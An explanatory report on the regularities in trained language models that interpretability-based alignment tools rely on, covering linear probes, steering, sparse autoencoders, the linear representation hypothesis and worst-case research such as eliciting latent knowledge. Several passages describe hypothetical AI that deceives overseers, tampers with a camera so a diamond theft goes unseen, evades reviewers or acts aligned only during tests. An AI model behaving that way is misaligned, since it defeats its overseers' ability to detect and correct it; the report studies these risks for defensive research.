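# Regularities in Trained Neural Networks That Alignment Tools Rely On

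## What do alignment tools assume about trained networks?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Some alignment researchers judge a system only by its outputs. Others read or change the network's intermediate computations, which is called white-box work. When white-box work succeeds, it does so because trained networks have regularities that no engineer put there. A concept such as "this request is harmful" often corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal states, and shifting those states along a few such directions can change how the network behaves. Training might have produced networks without these regularities, and then the simplest white-box tools would fail. Alignment researchers disagree about how far their tools can rely on the regularities, in today's networks and in later ones.

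### Activations and the tools that use them

A large language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, several thousand in a large model, and passes that list through a stack of layers. An activation is the list, or vector, of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token or input. A vector of *d* numbers is a point in *d*-dimensional space, so researchers speak of activation space and directions in it.

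Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds to the activation it receives instead of replacing it. If *x* enters a layer and the layer computes *f*(*x*), the next layer receives *x* + *f*(*x*). (The layer also uses the activations of earlier tokens to compute *f*, which gives it context.) This running sum is called the residual stream. Most probes read from it and most steering acts on it, because whatever an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

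Developers first train a language model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which yields a base model. They then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which consists of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Neither stage normally specifies what the activations should look like. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why activations develop some structure anyway. Text can refer to the Golden Gate Bridge by name, as San Francisco's most famous landmark, or in any of hundreds of languages. A network that maps all these descriptions to one internal state predicts the following words better, so training favours networks that do.

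Suppose a company wants to detect harmful requests to its assistant, such as a request for help emptying a stranger's bank account. It could use a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the model's activations. Engineers run the model on a few hundred harmful and a few hundred harmless requests, save the activation *x* at some middle layer for each, and fit a weight vector *w* and a threshold *b* so that *w*·*x* exceeds *b* for the harmful ones. A simpler method, difference-in-means, subtracts the mean activation on the harmless set from the mean on the harmful set. Both methods give a concept direction, a direction along which activations differ depending on whether the concept is present, and checking a new request takes one dot product.

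The usual score for such a detector is the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A detector with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. If one request in ten thousand is harmful, a probe that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about a hundred false alarms for each real one.

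A steering vector is a vector that engineers add to a model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour. For example, adding a multiple of the harmfulness direction may make the assistant refuse to give out a cake recipe. Directional ablation instead removes the part of an activation *x* that lies along a unit vector *v*, replacing *x* with *x* − (*x*·*v*)*v*. If the assistant's refusals then disappear, they depended on that direction. If nothing changes, either the direction was only correlated with refusal or the network had another way to produce it.

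Probes and steering vectors require researchers to choose a concept in advance, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE is a second network trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary of directions. For the bank request, it might return strong values on entries labelled "login credentials" and "theft", and zeros on nearly all of the tens of thousands of others. Researchers label each entry afterwards by looking at which texts activate it. Beckmann and Queloz describe the best-known case, in which Anthropic researchers found an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they fixed the entry's value at ten times its normal maximum and asked about the model's physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

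In a white-box audit, auditors search a whole model for hidden problems, using its weights and activations as well as its conversations. The company might suspect that its assistant helps with harmful requests whenever some unknown cue appears. Auditors could search past conversations for cases where a harmfulness probe scored high and the assistant helped anyway, use an SAE to see which other features were active in those cases, and then steer the model to trigger the behaviour on demand.

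### What each tool needs to be true

Linear probes rely on networks representing concepts as directions in activation space. This claim is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it has stronger and weaker versions. It could easily have been false. If harmful requests about money lay to the left of the harmless ones, and harmful requests about violence lay equally far to the right, the harmful and harmless means would coincide. Difference-in-means would then find no direction, and no single threshold along that line would separate the two classes.

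Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) assume that a network's activations can be decomposed into sparse features. This assumption rests on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by storing them as nearly orthogonal directions. This works because only a few features are active at once. If many were always active, an SAE might still reconstruct the activations fairly well, but its dictionary entries would not correspond to anything in particular, and their labels would be misleading.

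Steering works only if a few directions in activation space control behaviour. If refusal came from thousands of unrelated mechanisms, adding one vector would either do nothing or garble the text. A probe could still work in that case, because an activation can contain information that the network doesn't use.

Representation convergence is the tendency of separately trained models to place the same inputs in similar relations to one another. It matters whenever people apply a tool or a lesson from one model to another. Much alignment research uses small open models, or models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw. Without convergence, a harmfulness probe could still work on the model it came from, but an audit procedure's success on a test model would be weak evidence that it would work on the assistant a company sells. Audits rely on all four regularities to some degree because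 they combine the other tools.

### The case for planning against the worst

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment. In *My research methodology* (2021), he discussed how to avoid what he called egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. He observed that most possible techniques for avoiding it depend on detailed facts about what neural networks learn, how they generalise and how they change with scale. He wanted a training method, competitive with unsafe ones, for which nobody could tell a plausible story that ends in egregious misalignment, however those facts turned out. This is worst-case research, whereas average-case research looks for methods that work on the networks people actually train.

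Christiano said that his standard is much higher and might be impossible to meet, and he put the odds of finding a strategy that appears to meet it at 25–50%. He thought the search could be easier in some respects, because thinking up one way for an algorithm to fail is quicker than measuring how it behaves in practice, and because extreme toy cases are allowed. He also gave perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and only empirical work would matter, so he favoured doing theoretical and empirical work in parallel.

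Critics objected that Christiano's failure stories involve unrealistically simple networks. He replied that a method that fails on simple cognition is unlikely to work on complex cognition. On interpretability, he argued that a bigger and messier model is more likely to contain *some* neurons that people can easily understand, but less likely to be understandable in *every* part.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned this attitude into a procedure, a game between a "builder" who proposes training strategies and a "breaker" who looks for cases that defeat them. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor network forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people rate the forecast videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video is rated best. Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper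 with the camera, so the video looks fine. The predictor could forecast that video correctly only if its internal computation reflected the tampering, and the task is to extract this information.

The builder first proposes a reporter, an extra part of the network that draws on the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in words. Engineers would train it on easy cases where people are sure of the answer and hope that it generalises to hard ones. The breaker then names a test case in which the predictor and the human both reason with networks of probabilistically linked variables, but with different variables. The builder says training should find a "direct translator" that converts the predictor's variables into human ones. The breaker replies that training could instead find a "human simulator" that works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. Both reporters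 give identical answers on every training example, so nothing in the training data favours the translator. When the tampering is invisible to people, the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. The builder may still argue that the scenario is incoherent and demand more detail, but if that fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

The same worry applies to a harmfulness probe, because people label its training data. The probe may track harm itself or only what people would label as harm, and these differ when a request is harmful in a way no labeller can see.

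Christiano and colleagues do not excuse a strategy that fails in the test case just because networks probably do not work that way. Their reason is that a method could work for human-level AI but break soon afterwards, perhaps without warning and too quickly for anyone to develop a replacement.

The problem can also be studied experimentally. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) tested linear probes on models that gave untruthful answers in certain contexts. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training set. These results are promising for average-case research, but they leave the worst case open, because however many tests succeed, the probe could still fail on another network.

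In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, alignment researcher Abram Demski describes the game as cooperative. Both players are exploring the space of proposals, and each guards against a different kind of error. They want a robust plan, one that rests on few, plausible and explicit assumptions and reaches a meaningful guarantee by sound steps. Demski warns against reading the breaker's moves as forecasts. When researchers point out that an AI might seize control of its own reward signal, they mean that nothing in the reward signal rules this out, not that it will happen. The game also doesn't have to concern the worst case. If a builder assumes that at least one coin will land heads, the counterexample "all tails" is a serious worry with ten coins but a negligible one with billions.

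Alex Turner (TurnTrout) objected in the comments that the game leads people to condition on one speculative danger after another until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". In his example, developers reward a model for approaching a diamond. A breaker points out that the model might come to pursue the reward signal itself, and players often conclude that simple reinforcement learning cannot work. Turner would rather ask which training settings produce that outcome, which experiments could help narrow down. Demski replied that the game allows the builder to run the experiment, but he conceded a bias against such evidence because he did not see how to extend observations of present models to much more capable ones. Turner accepted that his complaint was about how people play the game and did not apply to the idealised version.

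Worst-case thinking covers several arguments that support different conclusions. One assumes an opponent, such as a misaligned AI that chooses its actions to evade reviewers and will find any gap they have left, however rare. Another claims that most of the networks training could produce are bad. In that case nobody is searching for a gap, so if half of those networks were fine, developers would have an even chance of getting a good one. Cryptographers use a third argument. They assume an eavesdropper on every message, although most messages have none, because a scheme that survives this assumption also works under milder ones.

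Another argument concerns where effort helps most. If the chance of success *p* follows a logistic curve as alignment research progresses, a little more progress raises it in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 when *p* is 1% or 99%. People who expect success should then prepare for worlds worse than they expect, and people who expect failure should prepare for better ones. Finally, a plan may face a hundred failure modes that are each improbable, even though the chance that at least one occurs is not small, and plans tend to go worse than their makers expect. Somebody who calls a threat to probes far-fetched therefore needs to know which argument the threat is based on. Measurements on ordinary networks can establish what the typical network is like, but not what happens once something is working against the probe.

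### The case for building on what networks do

Average-case researchers do not have to believe that the future will look like the present. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt has argued that it will not, and in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022) he restated his view that scaling alone will often give future systems capabilities nobody designed. But a finding can still hold after such a change even when a trend does not. In 2013 researchers discovered adversarial examples, inputs with tiny alterations that make a network err. Networks were still vulnerable after large-scale pretraining arrived and after models began to learn new tasks from a handful of examples, and adversarial training remained the main partial remedy throughout.

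Biology has a longer record of using simple systems to learn about complex ones. In the mid-twentieth century a group of scientists studied viruses that infect bacteria, although colleagues thought the viruses were too simple to learn much from. Their work helped found molecular biology, and most of its essentials also held for organisms with trillions of cells. Sceptics of the analogy reply that all life shares an ancestry and that the biologists already knew a good deal about larger organisms. Without that knowledge, someone who had studied only *E. coli* might wrongly conclude that humans reproduce by splitting in two.

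Defenders of the empirical approach concede that measurement would stop being informative if an AI much smarter than its overseers deliberately altered its own features to defeat interpretability tools. They reply that it would already be too late by then, and that the goal is to steer training away from ever producing such a system. Worst-case researchers also need assumptions, because no learning method can guarantee good predictions without assuming something about the data. The two sides disagree about which assumptions to make.

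ARC still works in a worst-case spirit. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, in which one ARC researcher speaks only for himself, describes the hope of estimating how often a model would behave catastrophically without having to observe a catastrophe in tests. The estimate must be "mechanistic", which ARC usually explains as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also applies to a network's parts. If two neurons are correlated on a hundred inputs, a researcher may not assume that they are correlated in general. Checking a probe on a thousand held-out requests and then trusting it on all others also breaks the rule.

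So far the approach works best on small networks with random weights, where ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling does. Trained networks are harder because they have structure, and ARC has no general method yet for finding and using it. Its researchers also suspect that the finished weights may not be enough to find it. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from running it, and the same could in principle happen to an algorithm inside a network. ARC therefore plans to watch structure form during training, which the researcher thinks is necessary for probes that hold up against an adversary.

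Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, also expects hard problems, but he sees interpretability as central to solving them. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he judged most language models of the time to be pretty well aligned and argued that the difficult cases had not yet arrived. People could still check the models' work directly, and the misaligned behaviour that had appeared was easy to spot. He had lowered his estimate of the chance that pretraining alone would cause catastrophic misalignment from 5–10% to 1–5%. He was most worried about reinforcement learning on tasks that reward influencing the world over long periods, which he had put at 20–25% in early 2024.

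Hubinger expects it to become harder to judge models by their behaviour as they grow more capable, but he sees no equally basic reason why it should become harder to read their internal computation. He argues that a more capable model can act aligned more convincingly during a test, but that it is not clear it can better avoid thinking about the test while doing so. His disagreement with someone who expects these tools to break depends on whether such thoughts stay readable in the model's activations as further training changes them. He looks for evidence largely in model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned in ways they know how to detect. He wants the next ones to come from long-horizon reinforcement learning.

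## Are concepts directions in activation space?

The harmfulness probe and the vector that steers a model towards refusal both depend on the linear representation hypothesis. Researchers use this name for several claims, and a network can satisfy one but not another.

### Displacements, readouts and sums

The oldest claim is that a concept is a constant difference between activations. In 2013 researchers noticed that, in networks trained to model text, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "king" from "queen". On this view, gender is a vector *v* that can be added to the vector for any male word to get the vector for its female counterpart. Difference-in-means estimates such a vector, and steering adds one to a network's activations.

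A linear probe relies on a linear readout, a weight vector *w* for which *w*·*x* predicts the concept from an activation *x*. A readout can exist even if the concept shifts different inputs' activations by different vectors. Activations for harmful requests could be widely scattered, and a probe would still work if a flat boundary separated them from activations for harmless requests.

According to the sum claim, the whole activation is *x* = *b* + *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + …, where *b* is a constant, each *v* is the vector for one concept, and each *a* measures how strongly that concept is present. SAEs rely on this claim and also assume that most of the coefficients are zero.

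A plain sum of vectors doesn't preserve order, as Zhang and McCoy (2026) point out in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. Suppose a network reads the digits 2, 1, 7 and has to repeat them backwards. If its activation were the sum of one vector per digit, it would be identical for 2, 7, 1. The network could use an unrelated vector for every pairing of a digit with a position, but with the same approach a language model would need a separate vector for every word in every grammatical role. Zhang and McCoy propose that networks instead multiply a vector for the content with a vector for the position (a tensor product), then add up the results.

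Zhang and McCoy tested this on small recurrent networks that had learned to copy or reverse six-token sequences. These networks read a sequence one token at a time and update a single activation at each step. With the final activation replaced by a sum built in this way, the networks still gave the right output 99.97% of the time. For sentences like "the actor will see the chef", similar sums captured over 60% of the variance in the activations of three large language models. If the proposal is right, the digit 1 has a different direction in each position instead of a single direction, although a linear probe can still read off the digit in any given position.

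Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, also distinguish versions of the hypothesis by how many features they cover. The strong version holds that networks represent all their features as directions, so one clear counterexample refutes it. The weak version holds that they represent at least some features this way, so no counterexample can refute it. Someone who wants to detect harmful requests needs a more specific claim than either version, namely that harmfulness has a direction in the model they are using.

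### Why a probe is not a steering vector

A small example shows why a probe's weights and a steering vector differ, even though both are lists of *d* numbers. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Activations for harmful requests have mean (1, 0), and those for harmless requests have mean (−1, 0). Within each class, both numbers are normally distributed with variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.8.

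Difference-in-means gives the direction (2, 0). The second number has the same average in both classes, so it carries no information about harm by itself. But when it is high, the first number is probably high too, for reasons unrelated to harm, and a good probe corrects for this by subtracting part of the second number from the first. Multiplying the difference in means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix gives the best linear probe, which is proportional to (1, −0.8) and lies about 39 degrees from the difference in means. With the threshold halfway between the classes, the difference-in-means direction classifies 84% of requests correctly and the probe classifies 95%.

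For steering, the ranking reverses. Adding (2, 0) to the harmless requests moves them exactly onto the harmful ones. Adding (2, −1.6), which follows the probe's direction and shifts the first number by the same amount, moves their mean to (1, −1.6). About 97% of harmful requests lie closer to the centre of their class than this point does. In a real network, later layers would receive an activation unlike those in training and might respond in unexpected ways.

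Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, generalize the distinction by considering a change of coordinates. If an invertible matrix *A* maps every activation *x* to *Ax*, a displacement *v* becomes *Av*. A probe's weights *w* must become *A*⁻ᵀ*w* to keep its outputs the same, where *A*⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of *A*. If *A* doubles the first coordinate in the example, the displacement goes from (2, 0) to (4, 0) and the probe's weights go from (1, −0.8) to (0.5, −0.8). The angle between them grows from 39 to 58 degrees, although the classes are exactly as easy to tell apart as before.

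Yao and colleagues prove that no rule for converting probes into displacements works in every coordinate system. A conversion needs an inner product, which defines lengths and angles. Researchers who accept the ordinary inner product can compare a probe with a steering vector by their cosine. To steer by adding the probe's weights to activations, they must also decide how much to add.

How much this geometry reflects what the model computes depends on where researchers measure it. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, matches a "query" vector from one token against "key" vectors from others by taking dot products. Transforming all the queries by a matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose leaves every dot product unchanged, so the angles among the keys can change without affecting the model's output. This particular transformation doesn't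 affect the residual stream, so it doesn't cast doubt on angles measured there.

One objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, and their geometry is a fact about the model people actually have. Yao and colleagues agree, but they want researchers to check that the geometry recurs across training runs before claiming anything more general.

### The causal version

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023), Park, Choe and Veitch aim to connect measuring a concept with intervening on it. Lee and colleagues call this the causal version of the hypothesis. The paper starts with concepts that pair words, such as male and female ("king", "queen") or English and French ("king", "roi"). The last step of a language model turns the final activation λ into probabilities using one vector γ for each word. The probability of a word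 *y* is proportional to exp(λ·γ(*y*)), so the log-odds of "queen" against "king" equal λ·(γ("queen") − γ("king")). If that difference points the same way for all male–female pairs, the shared direction γ̄ acts as a probe. The larger λ·γ̄ is, the more likely the female word is relative to the male one. This probe also avoids a weakness of probes fitted to data. If the French texts in a dataset were mostly about men, a fitted probe for French could partly detect men.

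Steering requires a different vector, λ̄. Adding it should make "queen" more likely relative to "king" without making "roi" more likely relative to "king". Its dot product must therefore be positive with the probe direction for gender and zero with the probe direction for language. The gender probe itself may fail this test, because the two probe directions are not necessarily perpendicular.

Training does not determine which inner product to use, because multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix and every λ by its inverse transpose changes the angles between concepts but preserves all the model's probabilities. Park and colleagues therefore require that concepts which can vary independently be at right angles, and they call an inner product that meets this requirement a causal inner product. They also assume, for example, that learning that a randomly drawn vocabulary word is French reveals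 little about whether it is male or female. This assumption narrows the choice to a family of inner products, from which they pick the simplest without claiming a principled reason. Multiplying a probe γ̄ by *C*⁻¹ then gives the steering vector λ̄ = *C*⁻¹γ̄, where *C* is the covariance matrix of the word vectors.

They tested the theory on LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words were much better aligned with each other than differences between random words were. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The French–Spanish direction separated passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias, but the male–female direction did not. Adding the male–female steering vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five, but it did not change the odds of "King" relative to "king".

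The theory covers only the last layer, while most probes and steering vectors act on middle layers. It also needs pairs of contrasting words, but *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended it to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal.

### The evidence depends on how researchers define a concept

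Word analogies were the first large test of whether a relation between words corresponds to a constant displacement between their vectors. To answer "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to what?", researchers compute the vector for *b* minus *a* plus *c* and pick the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. Lee and colleagues recount that word vectors from a system called GloVe reached 75% accuracy on one set of analogies but less than 30% on a larger set that covered more kinds of relation. Both tests used the same kind of vectors, so the gap reflects which relations the test-makers chose. Early tests also excluded the question's own words from the possible answers, which can only have helped the scores.

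Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a similar spread when he steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable for behaviours where the individual activation differences pointed in similar directions, and for behaviours where examples and counterexamples separated well along the steering vector. He concluded that steering fails when a single direction approximates the behaviour badly. He also compared steering vectors trained with seven different prompt wordings. The vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well, so even a steerable behaviour need not have one special direction.

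The board game Othello provides a clearer case because the state of the board is known exactly. Two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and a move flips any opposing discs that it encloses in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small transformer, OthelloGPT, to continue lists of moves with a legal move, without telling it the rules or that there was a board. Non-linear probes could recover the state of the board from the model's activations, but linear probes did poorly, which looked like evidence against linear representation.

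Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then probed the same network for whether a square belonged to the player about to move, to the opponent, or to nobody, instead of whether it was black, white or empty.

| Probe | Accuracy at the earliest layer | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
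| Non-linear: black, white or empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The linear probe for black and white improved little on the 61.8% scored by always guessing a square's most common state at that point in the game. This is because a direction for "mine" points towards black on odd moves and white on even ones, and a linear probe for colour averages the two away. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between "mine" and colour, but only "mine" has a linear readout.

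Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses this information. They pushed its activations along a probe direction to change a square from "yours" to "mine" and counted how many of its predicted moves were wrong for the altered board. The push reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for a more complicated non-linear method. So in this network the probe directions also served as steering vectors. The board doesn't fully explain the network's predictions, though, because from around the middle of the game the network sometimes settled on the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe could read the full board.

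The result has held up on other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports accuracies from 90.8% to 99.5% for "mine" and "yours", and finds that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer model. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method.

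### Circles, spirals and magnitudes

Othello board states turned out to have a linear representation, but some other concepts seem to need more than a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for concepts that need at least two dimensions in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). They excluded pairs of independent features that appear together, as latitude and longitude might, and sets of alternatives that never occur at once, such as breeds of dog. An SAE usually represents a two-dimensional feature with many similar dictionary entries, so they grouped similar entries and examined the groups. In the small model GPT-2, they found that days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century lie in order around circles. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

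The three claims do not all hold when the days of the week lie on a circle. A probe for "is it Monday?" can work perfectly, because a straight line can separate one corner of a heptagon from the other six. But no single displacement can represent "one day later", because the step from Monday to Tuesday points almost opposite to the step from Thursday to Friday. The sum claim still holds if a term in the sum can be a point in a plane instead of a multiple of one vector.

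To test whether models compute with these circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. They then changed the activation's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answers almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from another prompt. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as guessing would, so there is no sign that it uses the circle for this task.

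When Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B phrases like "very late on Monday", the activations moved round the circle of days towards Tuesday. This is evidence against the view that the days are seven separate features that never occur together. It is less clear how common features like this circle are. The circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 groups of dictionary entries on the measures of two-dimensionality, and the researchers found few other groups that they could interpret. They did not know whether such features are rare or whether their method misses them.

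Lee and colleagues list work that found spirals for the numbers in two-digit addition in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, and for the elements of the periodic table in Llama 3 70B. A simple spiral staircase fits in three dimensions, one for its height and two for its angle. Circles and spirals refute the strong version if it requires every concept to lie along one line, but not if it allows each concept its own small subspace. Engels and colleagues describe their circles as linear in this looser sense.

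A code based on magnitude also refutes the looser version. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) describes small recurrent networks that learned to memorise a sequence of tokens and repeat it. The networks marked each token's position by the size of its vector. For example, a network could add the first token's vector at full strength, the second's at a tenth and the third's at a hundredth. All three tokens share the same directions, so no subspace belongs to the second token alone. Reading the second token requires identifying the first and subtracting its vector, which no linear probe can do.

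Networks with 48 or 64 hidden dimensions learned only this solution. Networks with 128, 512 or 1,024 dimensions stored each position in its own linear subspace, although their behaviour was also compatible with a magnitude-based mechanism. Large language models have thousands of dimensions, so the pressure that produced the magnitude code may be weaker in them. But the paper notes that researchers' causal tests usually intervene only on linear representations. If large models contain codes of this kind, such tests would tend to miss them.

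### Why near-orthogonality proves little

Papers sometimes support the hypothesis by showing that the directions for unrelated concepts are nearly at right angles, but two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually are too. If we rotate the axes so that one of two random unit vectors lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's *d* coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/*d*, and a typical cosine is about 1/√*d* in size. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.016.

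Most pairs of the 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, as the theory predicts for concepts that vary independently. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* challenges this evidence because the same orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. The causal inner product adds to the problem by rescaling the space so that word vectors vary equally in all directions, which can make even random vectors nearly orthogonal.

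The exceptions to orthogonality are more informative, because random vectors would not overlap in meaningful groups. Directions for verb forms overlapped with one another, and so did directions for pairs of languages. Some of this overlap may come from how the researchers built the directions, since French–German and French–Spanish both start from French words. The steering results are also stronger evidence, because steering tests how the directions affect the model's output.

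Even a small cosine can matter when compared with this baseline. In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.1 between two concept directions is about six times the typical chance value. Real activations often vary much more along some directions than others, which raises the chance level, so measuring it with random vectors from the same space is safer than relying on the formula.

### Making the claim testable

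Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers cite the hypothesis to justify linear tools without testing it in the setting where they apply those tools. The survey argues that the hypothesis can only be judged true or false for a specific model, layer, concept and dataset. It also asks researchers to state whether they are claiming that the network forms a linear representation or that it uses one.

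A model forms a representation of a concept if, for some matrix *W* and constant *b*, *Wx* + *b* predicts the concept on that dataset with an average error below a stated tolerance. The model uses the representation if a specified change to it changes the model's output in the corresponding way. OthelloGPT passes both tests for "mine" and "yours", but the linear probe for black and white fails the first unless the tolerance is very large.

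The harmfulness probe's success on English requests at one layer of one model is evidence only about that case. Requests in other languages, other layers and newer models each need a new test. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this validation never ends, since researchers can always define finer concepts and developers keep replacing the models.

General theory could reduce that work, but so far theory and experiment mostly concern different layers. The theorems that formalise linear structure cover the last layer, where the model turns activations into word probabilities. In experiments, linear readouts are usually clearest and steering most effective in the middle layers, and several of the non-linear codes in the survey appeared in the last layer. Lee and colleagues list the reason for this mismatch as an open problem.

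## Does training guarantee linear structure?

A language model's architecture gives it some linear structure in the last layer, regardless of training. This structure concerns the odds of one next token against another.

### What the softmax gives for free

Park and colleagues' theory of probing and steering already relied on this structure. Let *f*(*x*) be the last layer's activation for a text *x*, and let *g*(*y*) be the vector that the model has learned for each token *y* in its vocabulary. The dot product *f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*) is called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the results. That sum cancels in the log-odds of two tokens, which leaves

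log [*p*(*y*₁ | *x*) / *p*(*y*₂ | *x*)] = *f*(*x*)·(*g*(*y*₁) − *g*(*y*₂)).

This is equally true of an untrained network with random weights, so it is no evidence that training has discovered anything.

When a request is followed by the question "Is this request harmful?", the log-odds that the assistant answers "Yes" against "No" are exactly linear in the last-layer activation at the end of the question. But a harmfulness probe usually reads the activation for the request alone, and the formula doesn't connect that activation to the later answer. The formula also doesn't cover concepts that many different tokens can express. For example, the odds that the next word is French rather than English are a sum of exponentials over all French words divided by a sum over all English words, and the logarithm of such a ratio is generally not linear in the activation.

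For many word pairs to share a direction, a further condition must hold. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) study when the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference for "lucky" and "luckiest". They prove that, ignoring parts of the vectors that never affect the output, this happens exactly when the log-odds within one pair are a fixed multiple of the log-odds within the other after every possible text. So parallel directions reflect a symmetry in the model's predictions, presumably learned from how people write. The condition is strict. In chess commentary, the odds of "queen" against "king" depend on the position on the board, while the odds of "aunt" against "uncle" hardly change, so a model that predicts such text well can't have exactly parallel differences for these two pairs.

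### When two models make identical predictions

A model's internal representation is identifiable if the model's outputs determine it up to a stated class of transformations. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved identifiability of this kind for the last layer of models that use the softmax formula. Their result concerns two models, (*f*, *g*) and (*f*′, *g*′), whose last layers both have *d* dimensions and which give every token the same probability after every text.

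1. Equal probabilities mean equal log-odds, so *f*′(*x*)·(*g*′(*y*₁) − *g*′(*y*₂)) = *f*(*x*)·(*g*(*y*₁) − *g*(*y*₂)) for every text and every pair of tokens.
2. Choose *d* pairs of tokens. Make the *d* difference vectors from one model the columns of a matrix *L*, and those from the other the columns of *L*′. The *d* equations then become *L*′ᵀ*f*′(*x*) = *L*ᵀ*f*(*x*).
3. If both matrices are invertible, *f*′(*x*) = *Af*(*x*), where *A* = (*L*′ᵀ)⁻¹*L*ᵀ. The matrix *A* does not depend on *x*, so a single linear map relates the two models on every text.

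The assumption in the last step is called the diversity condition. It requires more tokens than dimensions, and token vectors that spread out in all *d* dimensions. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and activations with at most a few thousand numbers, so it has far more tokens than dimensions.

The condition matters because, without it, part of the activation can vary without affecting predictions. If a model has three-dimensional activations but all differences between its token vectors lie in a plane, the component of the activation perpendicular to that plane has no effect. Two models can then make identical predictions even if that component takes arbitrary values in one of them. Marconato and colleagues extended the theorem to this case, and to models with different numbers of dimensions, by proving that a linear map still relates the parts of the activations that affect the output.

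Marconato and colleagues prove an "all or none" theorem about a property they call relational linearity. A model has this property for a question if adding the question after any request *s* changes the activation *f*(*s*) to *f*(*s* + question) = *Qf*(*s*) + *q*, where the matrix *Q* and vector *q* are the same for every request. A linear probe on *f*(*s*) alone can then predict the model's answer. If another model has *f*′ = *Af* for an invertible matrix *A*, substituting gives an equation of the same form, *f*′(*s* + question) = *AQA*⁻¹*f*′(*s*) + *Aq*. Hence, if the property involves only parts of the activation that affect the output, either all models with the same output distribution have it or none do.

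The theorem leaves open which of the two it is. It is meant to explain why a linear property found in one model should recur in others, and the paper leaves why such properties arise at all to future work. The guaranteed probe predicts the *model's own answer*, so if an assistant would answer "No" when asked whether a scam request is harmful, the probe will predict "No" too.

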